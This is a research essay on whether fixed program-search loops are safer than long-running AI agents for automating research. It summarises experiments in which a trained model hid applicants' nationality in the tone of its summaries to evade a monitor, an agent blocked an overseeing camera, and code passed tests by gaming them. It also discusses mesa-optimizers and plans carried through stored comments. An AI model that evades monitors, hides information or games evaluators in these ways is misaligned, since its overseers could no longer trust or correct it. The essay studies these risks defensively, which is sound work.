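Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs. OpenAI warns that the rest could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about ten earlier results from OpenAI. None of those ten had been peer reviewed when they came out in August. Epoch AI reduces the risk of a mismatch by fixing the formal statements before any model attempts them.

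The 722 manuscripts alone don't give a success rate, because that also depends on how many problems the model failed to solve. The August results had the same gap. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI had not disclosed the number of failures, their cost, or how much human guidance the model received. Failures can be very common. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that when Google DeepMind tried its Aletheia system on 700 open Erdős problems in December 2025, only 6.5% of its answers were useful.

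A fixed loop would struggle with many of these problems for a different reason. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, so the loop would have no graded score to select on unless someone devised one. The two approaches have therefore mostly succeeded on different problems, and their records are little evidence of which would do better on the same one.

### Where a fixed loop still has the advantage

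AgenticEvolve is the fairest comparison, because it uses the same models and tasks as OpenEvolve and reports results at equal cost. But it covers only two design tasks and fairly small models. In all of these comparisons, a stronger model may change the result by itself. Companies rarely reveal how much of a model's training rewarded long chains of actions, and an agent that works for a week probably depends more on such training than a model that writes one edit at a time.

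A fixed loop is easier to run in parallel. FunSearch could test about a million programs a day because its model calls didn't have to wait for one another. AVO explored about three ideas an hour, since each experiment depended on earlier ones. Running more agents at once adds separate searches but doesn't make any of them faster.

A fixed loop has only a limited advantage in reproducibility, because anyone can rerun its selection rule exactly but the model's answers still vary. AgenticEvolve's final scores were no more variable overall than OpenEvolve's.

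The two approaches differ more clearly in how easy they are to inspect. In a fixed loop, an operator can see which programs went into each prompt and which rule selected them. An agent's reasons for its choices are spread through a conversation that can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens. In half of the AgenticEvolve runs on the two design tasks, at least one agent had to replace its conversation with its own summary, so its later choices depended on what the summary kept.

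## Does keeping the long horizon in code remove the risks of long-horizon training?

A fixed loop can run for weeks without rewarding its model for anything beyond a single proposal, and an operator can inspect the rules that guide it. This suggests an argument that such loops are a safer way to automate research:

1. Rewarding a model for distant outcomes can teach it to pursue aims across many steps, including aims its developers don't want.
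2. A model that only has to write single proposals doesn't need such aims.
3. People can read the code that plans the search.
4. A long project can therefore run without a long-horizon optimizer hidden inside a neural network.

A loop with a frozen model adds no long-horizon training, but the model may already have had some, and the whole system could still reach a high score in ways nobody wanted.

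### Separate services and supervised steps

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that people can automate AI research with many separate tools, which he calls AI services, instead of one self-improving agent. One service might propose designs, another might implement them, and others might test or criticise the results. Such a system could develop agents without using any itself.

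Drexler also separates learning from performing. Developers can train an AI system, stop, and release a version that no longer changes. They can limit what information each component receives, what it keeps and how much computing it uses, even if they don't understand how it works inside. A search loop fits this description well. A frozen model writes programs, an evaluator tests them and a database stores them. The main difference is that Drexler's components are mostly specialists, whereas AlphaEvolve uses general-purpose models to propose programs.

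*The spectrum* (2022), by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought, makes a related distinction between two ways to supervise an AI system. In outcome-based supervision, developers adjust the system until its final results improve. In process-based supervision, they divide the task into short steps that people understand, and judge each step by whether it makes sense. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope in this second way. They understood the plan and the parts, so they didn't need to see similar telescopes succeed first.

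Search loops have features of both process-based and outcome-based systems. People understand how the loop divides the work, but it keeps a program because of its score, whether or not anyone understands the change. Ought classes the automatic search for neural network designs as outcome-based for this reason. Search loops such as FunSearch use the short steps that Ought recommends, but they lack process-based supervision because no one judges the reasoning behind each proposal.

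### What a distant reward taught a model about loans

A Google DeepMind experiment shows how a reward at the end of a task can change behaviour at the beginning. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash review invented loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the rewritten text. A second, frozen Flash model monitored the rewritten text and penalised any mention of nationality.

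The researchers built the data so that cheating would be rewarded. The correct decision matched the applicant's nationality in every case, but matched the sign of their cash flow in only 70% of cases.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's decisions scored higher than they could have without information about nationality. Yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, because the rewritten text conveyed nationality through its tone. One Welsh applicant, whom the data marked for acceptance, had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, which the model described as a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an otherwise identical English applicant, marked for rejection, it stressed how little money was left over. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's score fell sharply.

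Ordinary reinforcement learning trains action i to increase

rᵢ + γ · rᵢ₊₁ + γ² · rᵢ₊₂ + …

where rᵢ is the reward at step i, and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains it to increase

rᵢ + aᵢ

where aᵢ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. In the loan task, the monitor's penalty played this role. The table shows a simplified version in which a correct decision earns 1, neither summary triggers the monitor, and γ is 1.

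| Summary | Reward for the summary | Average reward for the decision | Ordinary signal for the summary | MONA signal for the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Tone reveals nationality | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Ordinary training favours the revealing summary because it leads to better decisions. MONA gives both summaries the same signal, so it doesn't train the model to prefer the revealing one. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its score. The researchers ran each training method five times, with the same rewards and penalties for both.

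Farquhar and colleagues also prove a more general result about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if controlling it directly could increase the agent's reward. When an agent trained with MONA chooses an action, it has this incentive over the current state, reward and approval, but not over later ones. It could still benefit from misleading the overseer about the current step.

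A frozen model in a search loop gets no reward, so the search gives it no training incentive to prepare for later steps. The systems that train on each new program's score come close to MONA, since their reward also excludes what happens in later generations.

### When the frozen partner carries the hidden plan

The protection disappears if the approval depends on what happens next. In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen model made the decision, and that model's success determined the approval for the summary. The model writing the summary then learned to reveal nationality again. It could exploit the frozen model's response to tone, so it no longer had to coordinate with its own later decision.

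Guidance-TTT, the search system with a small trained adviser, has a similar structure, because the adviser's reward is the score of a program that a frozen model writes in response to the advice. If a certain phrasing made the frozen model write code that exploited the evaluator, training would reinforce that phrasing, even if a person reading it noticed nothing wrong. The loan experiment shows that a one-step reward protects less when the step includes another model's response, but it doesn't show that this failure happens in program search.

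The evidence about long horizons is also limited. The experiments with language models had only two steps. To study longer horizons, Farquhar and colleagues used a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent gains a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. The researchers wanted it to push in one box, after which a camera would end the task, but it could block the camera and push in both. Pushing in one box in five steps would earn 0.95, while blocking the camera and pushing in both in 20 steps would earn 1.80. Training over longer horizons made blocking the camera more likely.

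These results show that training on distant rewards can teach models unwanted plans, which is the argument's first premise. They don't show how often this happens when companies train models on real research tasks that last hours. Farquhar and colleagues chose settings in which cheating increased the reward, and they consider MONA probably unnecessary for current systems. They worry about future models whose plans people can't evaluate.

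### What is known about the frozen model's training

The premise about single proposals is easiest to accept for a model that has only learned short tasks. Codey, the model used in FunSearch, comes closest, since its developers describe it only as a model further trained on code. AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, but Novikov and colleagues don't describe how these models were trained.

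Farquhar and colleagues describe Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model that FunSearch could later run on, as already heavily tuned for coding through both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In one experiment they had to tell it that it was a "bad programmer" so that their own training would have something to improve. They don't say how long the earlier training episodes were, so their description doesn't establish whether the model had long-horizon training. Reinforcement learning on code could mean rewarding one correct function or a day's work in a large codebase.

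In later work, Bhan and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write programs in a fixed loop, and NVIDIA used the same model as an agent that worked on kernels for seven days. The model still has the ability to work for a week when it is used to write a single program, whatever training gave it that ability, though the loop limits how much of it the model can use.

A model might plan even without long-horizon training. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models write coherent paragraphs even though they are trained to predict the next fragment of text. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes that GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. Imitating a planner for one answer is different from pursuing a goal through a whole search, but short-horizon training alone can't rule out planning inside the network.

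The best reply is that the loop limits what such a model can do. In each FunSearch call, the model receives two programs and returns one function, which runs in a sandbox without internet access. The model has no memory of the previous call and can't choose the next prompt. These limits apply regardless of its earlier training, but they are a form of containment, so their strength depends on the sandbox and the code around the model. An operator could instead use a model known to have had only short-horizon training and accept weaker proposals. StarCoder's results with FunSearch suggest that this is possible on some problems, although StarCoder did worse than Codey.

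### Selection without intention

The loop can find a program that exploits the evaluator even if the model has no bad intentions. If one proposal in 10,000 happens to do this and gets the highest score, the loop will keep it and prompt the model for variations. People would see the same result from an agent as deliberate cheating, but here it comes from selection among accidental differences between proposals.

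Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent cheating in a single step. In their programming task, a model wrote ten tests and then code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very simple tests, which made the code easy to write. MONA prevented this, and the resulting code did better on separate, high-quality tests. But under either method, a model could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. This cheat needs no preparation in an earlier step, so removing distant rewards doesn't prevent it.

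Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate. An AlphaEvolve proposal can be a program that runs for 1,000 seconds or trains a neural network. The proposal counts as one step in the loop, but the program may take millions of steps, and an overseer reading the code may not be able to predict them all.

The loop does make some exploits less likely. A multi-step reward hack needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Suppose the first half of such an exploit lowers a program's score by one point. In FunSearch, even at the highest temperature, a cluster with the lower score is about 22,000 times less likely to supply a parent than one scoring a point higher. The search would therefore usually abandon the exploit halfway, whereas a model trained on the final outcome could learn to take the first step despite the lower score.

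MAP-Elites weakens this protection because it keeps unusual programs even when they score lower. This helps the search escape dead ends, but it can also preserve half an exploit until another proposal completes it. The operator can see both halves in the database, but has to know what to look for among thousands of programs.

### When the evolved program is itself a search

In the matrix multiplication work, AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for a decomposition. The finished program is an optimizer, even if the language model wrote only short edits. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) draws a distinction we need to judge whether this undermines the argument.

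Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A route planner that compares possible routes is an optimizer, but a bottle cap is not, because it keeps water in a bottle only through its designer's work and does no searching itself. When a training process or other search produces a system that is itself an optimizer, they call the process the base optimizer and the system a mesa-optimizer. The danger is that the mesa-optimizer's objective may match the base optimizer's during training but differ from it elsewhere.

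One of their examples is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, since both earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent looking for red things would still navigate skilfully, but to a red object instead of a door.

AlphaEvolve's matrix program is less worrying. The researchers asked for a search algorithm, which Hubinger and colleagues class as meta-optimization because optimizing is the task itself. In mesa-optimization, a system develops an internal search because it helps with some other task. The matrix program's objective is also visible in its code, so an engineer can check whether it measures the error in the decomposition. That would be harder if the objective were spread across a network's weights.

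A loop could still produce optimizers that nobody asked for. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a simple model of when this becomes worthwhile. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. The base optimizer has P bits to spend on a system that must handle N different situations. It can tune the system for each situation in advance, or give it the ability to do x bits of searching by itself, which costs f(x) bits. The total available in each situation is

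(P − f(x)) / N + x

If P is 1,000 and f(x) is x², the total is highest when x is N/2, as long as that costs no more than P.

| Situations (N) | Advance tuning per situation (bits) | Search by the system itself (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 45 | 10 |
| 60 | 1.7 | 30 |

Almost all the work goes into advance tuning when there are two situations, but into the system's own search when there are 60. The numbers are invented and the model leaves out a lot, but it suggests that there is less reason for internal search in a rule for one stable workload than in a program that must handle many unfamiliar ones.

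Hubinger and colleagues expect penalties on running time to discourage mesa-optimizers, because searching takes longer than applying a ready-made rule. AlphaEvolve often gave programs 1,000 seconds to improve a single object, which favored internal search even though the programs faced only one situation.

Their analysis also supports the loop design. They expect that a network will benefit less from learning its own search algorithm if developers build one into the system by hand or give each system a narrow task. The loop does both, because it uses a fixed selection rule and asks the model for a single program at a time. This is a hypothesis about what training will produce, so it applies most clearly if developers also train the model for its role in the loop. Putting a finished general model into a loop doesn't remove an optimizer it has already learned.

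The same worry applies fully if the loop evolves neural networks. An operator can read the code that trains each network, but not what the network learns. The evaluator might keep a network that behaves like the agent looking for red things, because both possible aims score the same on its tests.

### Plans carried by text

A program in the database may contain comments, variable names and unused code, and a later prompt can include all of them. Text written in one call can therefore change the model's output in a later one, even though the model has no memory between calls.

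Selection can spread comments that help a model write better programs. Suppose two programs have the same score, but one contains a comment that raises the chance of a better child from 1% to 2%. After 100 children each, the program without the comment has a 63% chance of at least one improvement (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and the program with it has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Programs with the comment would tend to produce more successful descendants, even though no model earned a reward for writing it. The comment might suggest a sound numerical method or describe a flaw in the evaluator.

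Hubinger and colleagues expect a system that can save and recall information to be capable of more complex optimization, because it can continue a calculation instead of finishing it in one go. They were writing about memory inside a learned system, but a shared database outside the model could serve a similar purpose if the model used it to continue a plan.

Developers can guard against hidden information because the database holds ordinary text. An operator can search it, and code can delete comments and rename variables before building the next prompt. A model also gets no training reward for helping its descendants unless developers add one, and in FunSearch it can't control which programs go into the next prompt. Searching and editing the text work less well against information hidden in the structure of working code, just as the monitor in the loan experiment missed information hidden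 in tone.

The text that the model writes has more influence in newer systems. AlphaEvolve can evolve instructions for later prompts, GigaEvo stores the model's notes on what helped, and the frozen model in test-time memory evolution decides which idea to try with each parent. The selection code is still readable, but an operator who reads only the code would miss the part of the plan that the model writes during the search.

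A person can understand FunSearch's selection formula in a few minutes, but nobody could use it to predict which of a million programs will score highest. The code shows why the loop chose a particular parent program, but someone still has to examine the final program before using it.

### Would competition favour agents anyway?

Even a much safer design helps little if companies don't use it. Gwern argues that companies will prefer agents because customers want systems that act and not just advise, and because acting makes a system more intelligent.

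The first reason depends partly on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If one step takes half of a process's time, eliminating the other steps can at most double the speed. The slowest step is often the one people do. In the computer systems work by Cheng and colleagues, a search took up to five hours, but people spent a few hours to a few days preparing each problem. With 16 hours of preparation and a five-hour search, an instant search would make the project only 1.3 times as fast (21/16). An agent that halved the preparation time would make it 1.6 times as fast (21/13). Commercial pressure is therefore strongest to speed up formulation, which a fixed loop leaves to people.

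The second reason is that a system can learn more if it chooses its own data, experiments and computing time. The Go program AlphaGo played at professional level after learning from human games, but it surpassed people only after playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool.

That last step shows what an ideal agent could do, which may differ from what a company can build on a given budget. Many of Gwern's examples also don't need a model with long-horizon training. Ordinary code can use earlier results to choose the next experiment, as FunSearch does when it picks programs by score. In the AgenticEvolve comparison, the benefit seemed to come from experiments between submissions, and letting the agent choose the parent had no clear benefit. A fixed loop could allow a few experiments per call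 and keep the longer-term choices in code.

Some of the applications in Gwern's essay are now evidence against its argument. The essay quotes a list by Google's Jeff Dean of uses for machine learning in place of hand-written rules, including job scheduling, chip design and fast kernels. AlphaEvolve has since produced readable code for all three. For scheduling, Google preferred that code to a neural network partly because engineers could read it, so readability can be a commercial advantage.

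Drexler similarly argues that customers value a completed task whether or not an independent agent did it, so he sees surprisingly little practical reason to build general self-modifying agents. But he expects people to build them unless someone actively prevents it, because many want to. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on a website accompanying a book about AI risk, gives a less optimistic account of the market, saying that companies are making AI more agentic because users want it.

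The history of machine learning somewhat supports Gwern's argument. According to Ought, researchers first built vision and language systems from more structured parts, then replaced them with networks trained as a whole. The same could happen to search loops. A developer who starts with fixed code might train the model on each result, then reward it for the results of programs descended from its own, and finally let it choose the parent programs. Each change could improve the score a little while moving more of the plan from the code into the model's weights. Drexler himself warns that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

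Competition seems unlikely to eliminate fixed loops where evaluation is automatic and the finished code has to be readable. It seems more likely to lead to the use of agents in work with vague goals and many changes of direction, which is also where people would find a long-running plan hardest to check.

### Faster AI development

This argument covers only the behaviour of the system doing the research, not what people do with the results. A kernel that speeds up AI training has the same effect whether an engineer, a frozen model in a loop or an agent wrote it.

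The measured effect is small so far. AlphaEvolve's heuristic cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so a 100-day training run would finish one day sooner. Ten further savings of 1% would compound to a 9.6% cut. Search loops are one way that AI can help build the next AI without any long-horizon agent, though these figures are not evidence that they are about to cause runaway progress.

Drexler expects this process to matter much more eventually. As AI takes over more research tasks, each improvement can speed up the next, and he sees no obvious limit to the pace, though he thinks people could still control the process. He therefore thinks a collection of bounded tools could produce the extremely rapid progress that many people associate with a self-improving agent.

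A faster kernel can also help with the long-horizon training that the loop avoids. If it shortens each training step, developers can give another model more of that training on the same budget, and the loop's safety doesn't extend to that model.

Search loops could also speed up the development of powerful models more than the work needed to manage them. Ought lists AI alignment and AI policy among the tasks that lack good outcome data, because success may take years to recognise. A loop can time a kernel in seconds but can't easily score a plan for governing a new technology. Some safety research can be scored automatically, such as work on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and faster computing helps safety researchers too, but the design of a loop doesn't ensure that safety work keeps up with model development.

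People would have to limit this risk outside the loop, by deciding which problems to give it, who may use the results and how quickly to deploy new models.

### Which protection comes from which part

The protections have different sources, so losing one doesn't mean losing them all. The table shows what remains if the frozen model has already had long-horizon training.

| Source | Protection | Does it survive earlier long-horizon training? |
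|---|---|---|
| Short training | The model has had no reward for setting up later steps | No |
| Short training | The search adds no such reward | Yes, but it doesn't undo the earlier training |
| Readable code | People can check how the loop chooses parents and builds prompts | Yes, though the model's own notes may also steer the search |
| Readable code | Each call has limited information and few possible actions | Yes, if the code and sandbox enforce the limits |
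| Evaluator | The loop rejects programs that fail its tests | Yes, but only for faults that the tests detect |

An operator who doesn't know a model's training history can't rely on the protection in the first row. An outsider using AlphaEvolve is in this position, but can still benefit from strict limits on each call and a good evaluator. The limits restrict what the model can do during the search, though a well-contained model can still produce a harmful program. The evaluator helps determine what kind of program comes out of the search, but a program can pass every test even if the model had far more access than it needed.
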